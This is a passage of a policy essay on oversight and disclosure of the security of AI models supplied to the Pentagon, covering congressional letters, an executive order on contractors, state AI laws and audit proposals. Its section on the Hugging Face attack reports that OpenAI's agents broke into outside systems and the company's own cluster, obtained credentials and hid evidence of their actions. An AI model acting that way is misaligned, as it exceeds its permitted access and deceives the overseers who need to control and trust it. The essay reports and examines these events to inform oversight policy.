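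Most of Warren's questions concern surveillance and autonomous weapons. In one closer to security, she asked how much of the Pentagon's queries, data and results the companies' cleared staff can see on a classified network. Staff need some access to notice that someone has hijacked an agent, but full access would let them leak a great deal. She did not ask how the companies protect their weights, screen employees or check training data. The contracts themselves might have settled those matters, but answers to her questions would not have.

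No reply from the Pentagon or the seven companies appears to be public. Some may have answered privately, and others may have been unable to share terms the Pentagon had classified. The public did learn from Warren's letter that earlier requests from Congress had produced no details beyond the phrase about lawful use.

The recipients could legally ignore Warren's letter because it was not a subpoena. She sits on the Armed Services Committee, but her party was in the minority. The Justice Department has long held that the executive branch has to respond only to Congress as a body and to those with delegated authority, such as committees. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026) explains that, on this view, individual members have no such authority.

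### Reported AI errors and the inspectors general

In September, senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for an investigation instead of documents. They wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They wanted inspectors general, agencies' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to the facts of two reported AI failures, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*.

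One case was an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February, which killed nearly 200 children and adults. The senators cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data. In the other case, the military called off an operation after circulating intelligence that may have included something an AI model made up. CNN reported that the intelligence wrongly described a Chinese ship as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

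The senators relied on press reports and did not establish that AI caused either failure. There is a stronger case for blaming AI in the ship incident, if a model did invent the cargo. In the Minab case, CNN reported that commanders had disregarded a warning that their intelligence was badly out of date, so a better model might not have helped. The reports describe unreliable information and do not suggest that anyone had stolen or tampered with a model.

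An inspector general could find out which company's model was involved, if any, and whether the contract required tests that might have caught the error. Inspectors general can subpoena a contractor's documents, which an individual senator cannot. But they do not have to investigate when senators ask, and the defence secretary can, on national security grounds, stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an investigation. The inspector general must then inform Congress. The three senators also asked for more openness about the findings, since a classified report could answer their questions without informing the public.

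### The president's order on requests from Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14438 on 20 November 2026, 17 days after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The White House's *Protecting the Executive's Privileges and Enhancing Efficiencies in Federal Contracting* (2026), as the order is titled, took effect at once. It gives federal contractors and their subcontractors two main duties:

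1. They must immediately notify the White House and the contracting agency of "any pending or future congressional request" about their work or communications with the executive branch.
2. They must follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency has determined are protected by executive privilege.

Executive privilege lets the president keep some government deliberations from Congress, the courts and the public. Presidents of both parties have used it, but it is "far from absolute", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding* (2026). If a contractor disobeys Trump's order to check with the White House, agencies must consider ending its contracts or barring it from new ones.

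#### The reasons and the objections

The White House mainly argues that officials will hesitate to share sensitive information with contractors who might pass it to Congress. The order also warns of duplicated legal work, because a company may not know what the government wants to protect. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the threat as "congressional overreach".

The confidentiality argument has some force for AI developers. OpenAI's cleared engineers may hear about government plans that the company's lawyers would not recognise as sensitive. Holland & Knight's *Between A Rock And A Hard Place* (2026) also points out that consulting the agency before answering Congress is established practice. However, other rules already bar companies from giving classified information to people not entitled to it. The order therefore mainly adds control over unclassified discussions, some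 of which may be merely embarrassing.

Critics object most to the order's penalties and breadth. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the order "clearly unconstitutional" in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*. Representative Jamie Raskin, who is expected to chair the House Judiciary Committee, called it "unprecedented and blatantly unlawful", according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026).

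Mayer Brown, a law firm, notes that the order is broader than a Justice Department opinion of 10 August 2026 on privilege and private advisers. The opinion covers confidential communications that relate to official presidential decisions and involve or reflect exchanges with the president or his direct advisers. Most emails between a developer and a Pentagon contracting officer would probably fall outside the opinion, but the order still requires the developer to notify the White House when Congress asks for them.

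#### What happens if Congress issues a subpoena

The order does not change a company's legal duty to obey a valid subpoena. Refusing to comply can lead to prosecution for contempt of Congress, and obstructing an inquiry is a separate crime. National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* warns that the order gives contractors no explicit protection from either charge.

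The administration can act faster than Congress. It can move to end a contract soon after a company disobeys the president's instructions, whereas contempt charges depend on the Justice Department, which is unlikely to prosecute a company for following them. However, the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena against a private company, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt charge, so a later administration could prosecute. Tillipman (2026) describes the choice in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority* as one between "existential risk" now and contempt proceedings later.

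The closest precedent is from 1976, when the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from giving a House subcommittee letters about wiretaps. AT&T was willing to hand them over. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both the department's and the House's claims to absolute authority and told them to negotiate, and they eventually settled.

Suppose a committee investigates a break-in at an AI developer and subpoenas its Pentagon contract, its security logs and its emails with officials about the attack. The order covers withholding only privileged communications. Some of the emails might qualify, but the developer's own logs should not, and the signed contract fits poorly because it records a decision rather than the discussion behind it. The developer would still have to notify the White House first. The order sets no time limit for the review that follows, and lawyers at Snell & Wilmer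 warn that this could delay investigations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*.

Warren's July letters may also fall under the order, because it applies to pending requests. A company that had not answered her by 20 November may now have to report her letter to the White House. Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether "congressional request" includes letters from individual members, but a cautious company would assume that it does.

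The order also may not cover every AI supplier. Taft's *Executive Order 14438 Creates New Notice And Coordination Requirements For Congressional Requests* (2026) interprets it as applying to procurement contracts. Other transaction agreements are by definition not procurement contracts, so a start-up with only a prototype agreement could argue that it is exempt. That argument would be risky for a developer that also held an ordinary federal contract. Mayer Brown warns that the order could reach any company with such a contract, even when Congress is asking about a matter unrelated to it.

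Oracle, one of the eight companies on the classified networks, could face the problem early. Its executives testified to the two veterans' affairs committees shortly before the order, and its chairman, Larry Ellison, was due to testify on 10 December about a health records contract.

### Reports, auditors and employees

Congress can avoid a fight with contractors by requiring the Pentagon to report to it. The enacted defence act required two AI security documents in 2026, a status update under section 1513 in June and a report under section 1512 in August. Neither appears to be public, and neither the Pentagon nor the committees seem to have announced their delivery. The act does not require publication, so the Pentagon may have met the deadlines. The briefing on insider threats that Senator Jim Banks requested in October would also be for congressional staff, not the public.

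In October 2025 Hegseth ordered Pentagon staff to clear all contact with Congress, including required reports, with the department's legislative affairs office. The inspector general's office is exempt. A spokesman said the department wanted to communicate more accurately and was not changing "how or from whom Congress receives information", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOD Staff's Congress Interactions Need Pentagon OK*. But the rule makes it harder for an engineer to tell a committee informally that a report understates a weakness.

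The Government Accountability Office (GAO) publishes most of its audits, so its findings reach the public more often than briefings do. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported in October that the GAO had found the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February. This finding is more concrete than anything the public learned from Warren's letters, though it concerns the Pentagon's staff rather than a supplier's security.

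GAO's access to a developer's own records is less certain. A prototype agreement must generally let GAO examine the company's records if it provides for payments of more than $5 million. The announced ceiling of OpenAI's 2025 award is far above that limit, but the potential value listed in its contract record is below it. If the lower figure counts, the Pentagon may not have had to include a clause giving GAO access. Arnold & Porter asks whether a request from GAO, which works for Congress, would trigger the notice duty in the November order.

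#### Employees who go to Congress

Employees may know about weaknesses that audits have missed. Federal law prohibits defence contractors from punishing employees who tell Congress, an inspector general or GAO about certain kinds of misconduct. These include gross mismanagement of a contract, a violation of law related to it, and a substantial and specific danger to public safety. An engineer who reported to any of them that the company had lied about its cybersecurity score would have a strong claim to protection.

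The claim is weaker if the company guards its weights badly but has broken no rule. The engineer would then have to reasonably believe that the poor security amounted to gross mismanagement or a danger to the public. The law refers to contracts and grants, so a company with only an "other transaction" agreement might dispute whether it applies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a pending bill, would protect reports of security vulnerabilities more directly.

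The November order concerns requests from Congress, so it does not clearly apply to an employee who approaches a committee unprompted. Mayer Brown notes that the order does not address the existing protections for contractors' employees. Tillipman says those protections would not stop the government from ending a company's contract for answering Congress.

### The new Congress in January

Democrats will take over as committee chairs when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Chairs set the agenda for hearings and can normally issue subpoenas or ask their committees to approve them. The Senate Armed Services Committee could then use a subpoena to demand answers to Warren's questions. Warner, Reed and Coons could have their committees investigate the two reported AI errors if they become chairs, as senior members of a new majority usually do.

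Democrats have made federal contracting a priority, but AI security will have to compete for their attention with the targets they have named, which include the White House ballroom and companies linked to the president's family. They may also struggle to get officials to testify, because on 16 November the White House counsel, Will Scharf, told agencies to obtain his office's approval before their employees agree to appear.

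Committees can sometimes compromise with the administration by reading documents in private. Members with access to a secure room could check whether all eight agreements require the reporting of stolen weights without revealing the terms to a foreign intelligence service, though the public would have to trust the members' account. If the administration refuses to let them read the agreements, a committee may have to go to court, and a case that began in January could easily outlast OpenAI's prototype agreement, which runs until June 2027.

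## Disclosure that would let outsiders judge a system's security

Even if committee members get to read the Pentagon's AI agreements in a secure room, most voters, journalists and researchers never will. They can still judge a developer's claim to be secure if they have four pieces of information:

1. A standard that names the attackers the defences should stop and the systems they protect.
2. Evidence that the developer met the standard, with dates and methods.
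3. A checker who does not depend on the developer for money, access or future work.
4. A record of failures, such as thefts, escapes and tests that went badly.

Anthropic's published security goal is a usable standard because it specifies which attackers it covers, but readers have to take the company's word that its defences meet that standard. A lack of reported break-ins would not prove that they do, since a company that never looks for intruders would have none to report.

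### Publication rules and pledges

Developers usually publish a system card with a major new model. The card describes what the model can do, how it behaved in safety tests and which safeguards the company added. A good card has plenty of evidence on jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities, sometimes with results from outside testers, but usually much less on how the company protects the model's weights. The developer chooses most of the tests and writes up the results.

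California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, makes part of this practice compulsory. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from outsiders and employees. When they deploy a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false statements about these matters, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But each company writes its own standard, and the law does not require anyone outside the company to check whether it meets that standard.

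Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Stolen weights count only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model without triggering a report. A federal discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, whether or not it causes death or injury.

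The California law, SB 53, also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents covered up evidence of their actions around the time of the Hugging Face attack, so the company arguably had to report this to California by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. SB 53 exempts such reports from the state's public records law, so the public could not have requested this one. From 2027 the state will publish an anonymised summary of these reports each year.

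New York has also enacted a law, the RAISE Act, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law more closely. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Neither state requires an independent audit.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits, but only from 2028, and outsiders will gain little from them unless auditors can publish at least their conclusions. Under California's AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol in a state register, and people could report their misconduct. Outsiders could then find out who is auditing a system, though enrolment would not prove that an auditor can recognise a poisoned model.

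Under the federal draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, licensed organisations would audit developers and judge whether their safety measures are adequate. The test of adequacy is loose, because a model passes if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model could therefore pass with weaker security than a less useful one. The draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state AI laws, which suggests it would displace at least some of the state rules.

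#### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Under the one-page text, each company agrees to four steps:

- monitor its models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
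- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in "an independent external auditor or evaluator";
- have an independent committee of its board receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signers did not agree on a common auditor or testing method. They also did not promise to publish the auditors' findings. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) concern how models behave and do not mention stolen weights or disloyal staff. A board committee could use the auditors' reports to fix serious faults, but outsiders would know only that an auditor had visited, and only if the company told them.

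The signers accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (about 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Two of the companies had already promised more access on 12 September, when Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who spends months inside a company can watch how staff handle the model weights, which no test of a model would reveal. The value to outsiders will depend on who pays the evaluators and whether they can publish criticism without the company's approval.

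| | Standard | Evidence for readers | Independent checker | Record of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards (mostly voluntary) | Set by the developer | Test results for the model | Sometimes, by invitation | Mainly failures in tests |
| SB 53 (law, in force) | Developer's own published framework | Summaries of risk assessments | None required | Reports to the state; yearly summary from 2027 |
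| RAISE Act (law, from January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | State office, but no required audit | Reports to the state within 72 hours |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Four general commitments | No duty to publish | Auditor chosen by the company | Reports to a board committee |
| Embedded evaluators (pledges) | Not settled | Depends on the right to publish | Yes, if the terms protect them | Depends on the right to publish |

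#### A version that only the military uses

A system card for a commercial model does not describe a version tuned for military use, and the developer may never publish a separate card for that version. The EU's code does not cover a model supplied only to the Pentagon.

SB 53 may require some of this disclosure. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party. The Pentagon is a third party, so a military version could require its own report. But the developer may omit information to protect national security if it describes and justifies the omission as far as it can. The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. It does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a Pentagon contract that forbade disclosure could override it.

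The White House accord states no exception for military versions, but it gives the public no right to information about them. Embedded evaluators could watch a company train a military version on unclassified systems, but they would need security clearances and the Pentagon's consent to see how it runs on a secret network.

### What the Transparency Index found

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored AI developers on their openness since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition. The researchers wrote 100 indicators, each worth one point, and contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent.

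Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. The companies could then challenge their scores or provide more information, and their scores rose by almost 10 points on average.

The 13 companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. The average was 58 in 2024, but 55 of the indicators were new and the team made others stricter, so part of the fall reflects a harder test. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also urges caution about the comparison. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 per cent to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and the change in criteria does not obviously explain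 that decline.

The results on theft are more encouraging. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their weights. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the Biden administration had published nothing about their weight security by the end of 2024. The two groups of companies differ. But Wan and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to disclosures made for the index, so public scoring can draw out some information without a law.

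The index scored only four of the eight companies with classified network agreements, namely OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Nvidia declined to take part, and the researchers did not score Oracle or Reflection. xAI received no points in the group of indicators that includes theft prevention. The published breakdown implies that the other three earned the theft-prevention point. xAI had given the public no basis for judging how well it protects its model weights, though they may be well protected.

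A point for theft prevention also shows only that a company has described its measures, not that they would prevent theft. Five of the 13 companies named the outsiders they had hired to evaluate risks, and three published evidence that their safeguards work. Only IBM published a risk evaluation that other researchers could repeat. The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so a military buyer can learn little from them about a newer model or one tuned for classified work.

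### What outsiders saw of the Hugging Face attack

Two reports on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026 show how much outside access can add. OpenAI's report is 38 pages long. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is 91 pages long. Two METR researchers wrote it with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes the terms OpenAI set for three researchers who studied its agents' logs. The company invited them for two days from 29 July and asked them back twice, for a total of six days. They could study the logs only in OpenAI's offices. Their investigation covered one week, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months.

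OpenAI shared more than 1,000 very long transcripts. Each METR researcher would have had to read at least 55 a day to finish them all in six days. The researchers had AI models do much of the reading, including models similar to those in the incident. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, said the team learned some of the main facts about how the agents organised themselves only on its last day.

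Despite these limits, the outsiders gave a much fuller account of the agents' planning and deception than OpenAI did. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) judged that OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew, left the main questions unanswered, and contained little reflection on the company's decisions and safety culture. This is one commentator's judgement, but the difference in detail supports it.

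The outsiders could not examine a part of the incident that may matter more to the Pentagon. During the two months, the agents also got into a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained credentials that exposed some internal data to the public internet. OpenAI's report covers the whole period, but in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood, told reporters that this break-in was probably more important than the attack on Hugging Face for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. The break-in is also better evidence of how well the company could protect its weights.

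OpenAI was not required to give outsiders access, and a spokesperson said the collaboration "sets an important precedent". But researchers who need a company's permission to investigate have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In a footnote, the researchers acknowledged that their work depends on "strong working relationships with companies". Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, noted that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

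The Pentagon could settle the terms of an investigation before the next incident. A contract could require a supplier to admit an investigator the government chooses, provide the logs for the whole incident and allow an unclassified report. The investigator could then start within days, without negotiating over which week to examine.

### Reporting on security without exposing weaknesses

Governments often publish a summary of a secret report and put the details in a classified annex. A pending Senate bill, the Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act, would similarly require the NSA to write guidance on protecting advanced AI and send two reports to the intelligence committees, each with an unclassified version for the public. The first would be due 180 days after enactment and the second a year later, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection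 for Sensitive AI Systems*.

For each supplier, the summary could give the standard, the date of the last assessment and the overall result, and the annex would describe the faults. Officials might be tempted to put anything embarrassing in the annex, so Congress should specify the questions the summary must answer. An inspector general who had read both parts could confirm that the summary was fair.

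An auditor's opinion reveals even less detail. Readers of a company's accounts see a short statement that the accounts are sound, or sound except for a named problem, without seeing every invoice. Cloud companies already buy similar reports on their security. In the American SOC 2 scheme, an accounting firm examines a company's controls on one date or over several months. Customers usually read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, but a shorter version, SOC 3, can be public.

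An AI auditor would need a standard to test against, and RAND's five security levels are a good starting point. The auditor's opinion might state that the auditor tested a developer's protection of its weights from January to June and found that it met level 3, except for one fault the developer has since repaired. If the opinion also covers the model's resistance to hijacking, it should name the version tested, because the next version may behave differently.

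Statistics published after a delay can build a record of failures without exposing individual cases. The pending Secure AI Development Act, introduced in the Senate on 21 July 2026, is meant to improve tracking of AI security and safety incidents, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). Because there are so few frontier developers, readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous entry describes. Delaying publication by a year and grouping incidents by type would make this harder.

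The small numbers also limit what a clean record can prove. Even if every theft of weights comes to light, and none occurs at any of eight suppliers in a year, each supplier could still face a yearly risk of almost one in three, by the same arithmetic as for the UK institute's 122 test runs. Readers would learn more from failed attempts and near misses because there are more of them.

The software industry handles individual flaws through coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw tells the developer privately, and they agree on when to publish it, often about 90 days later, so that the developer has time to fix it. This is harder with AI models because there may be no complete fix for a prompt injection, and an attack on one model may work on a competitor's. The finder may so need to warn several developers and then publish the type of weakness without the exact text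 that exploits it.

Researchers will report flaws more readily if they know where to send them and trust the developer not to sue. One group of indicators in the Transparency Index covers policies on these matters, along with incident reporting and cooperation with governments. OpenAI met 71 per cent of the indicators in this group, Amazon 57 per cent, Google 43 per cent and xAI none. Outsiders cannot test a model on a classified network, but they can test its commercial version. If they find a flaw, the developer should tell the Pentagon whether the military version has it too.

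### Sorting ten facts about one model

Suppose planners use a commercial developer's model on a secret network. Officials could decide what to disclose about its security by weighing how much each fact would help an attacker against how much it would help a reader judge the system. The table sorts ten such facts.

| Fact | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The security standard in the contract and the attackers it should stop | Public | The other facts mean little without it, and it does not reveal how the defences work |
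| The auditor's name, opinion and date of assessment | Public | Readers can see who checked the system and whether the result is out of date |
| The deadline for reporting stolen weights | Public | It is a rule for the supplier and gives no information about the network |
| The number of serious incidents at all suppliers, by type | Public, after a year | Delay and grouping help hide individual cases |
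| The exact version of the model in use | Congress only | An attacker could practise on a similar commercial copy |
| How often hijacking attempts succeed against this system | Congress only | Members need it to judge the risk, but a high rate would invite attacks |
| The security requirements that the Pentagon has waived | Congress only | A waiver points to a weak spot, and members should know who accepted the risk |
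| A full account of each serious incident | Congress only, until a public version is safe | It may reveal secret missions or faults that nobody has repaired |
| The exact attacks that worked in tests | Withheld | Only the people testing and repairing the system need them |
| Where the weights are stored and who can copy them | Withheld | A thief or a foreign recruiter could use names and locations |

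"Withheld" here means left out of routine reports. An inspector general could still examine these facts, and a committee could ask for them if it suspected an official was hiding a failure.

Whether to publish the hijacking rate is a hard question, because CAISI has published similar results for commercial models and they help buyers. A developer could publish the rate for its commercial model while the Pentagon sent Congress the rate for the secret system, where the tools and permissions differ. Waivers are also a hard case, because keeping them secret protects the officials who grant them from scrutiny as well as protecting the network. The Pentagon could publish how many waivers it has granted without identifying which requirements it waived.

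The right amount of disclosure depends partly on the network. GenAI.mil has so many users that the Pentagon could hardly keep its model versions secret, so it might as well publish them.

### Objections to disclosure

Security officials worry that disclosure would help attackers, and it would if it revealed unrepaired faults, storage locations or working attacks. A general standard is much less useful to a spy, who already expects a military supplier to encrypt its weights. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can describe their theft protections in the detail the index requires with "minimal, if any, loss to security". They have not measured that loss, but Anthropic and Google gave enough detail to receive the index's point for describing these protections. Both companies still cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

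Harmless facts can also reveal sensitive information when combined. If an auditor adds an exception to an opinion soon after the Pentagon announces a new site, readers may guess that the problem is at that site. Someone with access to the secret details should therefore review the planned disclosures together before publication.

False assurance may be the greater danger, because a buyer who sees a favourable audit opinion might skip tests that would have found a serious flaw. The auditor may have examined only a small part of the company, just as a CMMC score can leave out the systems where a developer trains its models, and the model may have changed since the audit. An opinion would mislead fewer people if it stated which systems the auditor examined and expired after a significant change. Auditors should also try to break in, because written policies do not show whether staff follow them.

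Even an accurate transparency score can mislead people who mistake it for a security score. IBM's 95 points, for example, do not show that its model is harder to hijack than Google's. This is a reason to explain the score clearly, but not to stop publishing it, because buyers without any information have to rely on the developer's marketing.

The last objection is that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them. Under the White House accord, each company chooses its own auditor and could replace one who finds too many problems. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests a remedy. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their pollution readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal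 limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund and let a government body assign the auditors. An AI auditor's work would be harder to recheck than a pollution reading, because two skilled teams may find different flaws in the same model. Qualified people are also scarce, and many move between companies and research groups. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead authors, took a role at Google in October 2025. The team had already finalised the scores, and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

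On classified networks, the Pentagon could use its own assessors, who are not paid by the developer. But they work for the department that chose the model and may feel pressure to approve it. The GAO works for Congress and would face less of that pressure, though it would need the contract to give it access to the developer's records.
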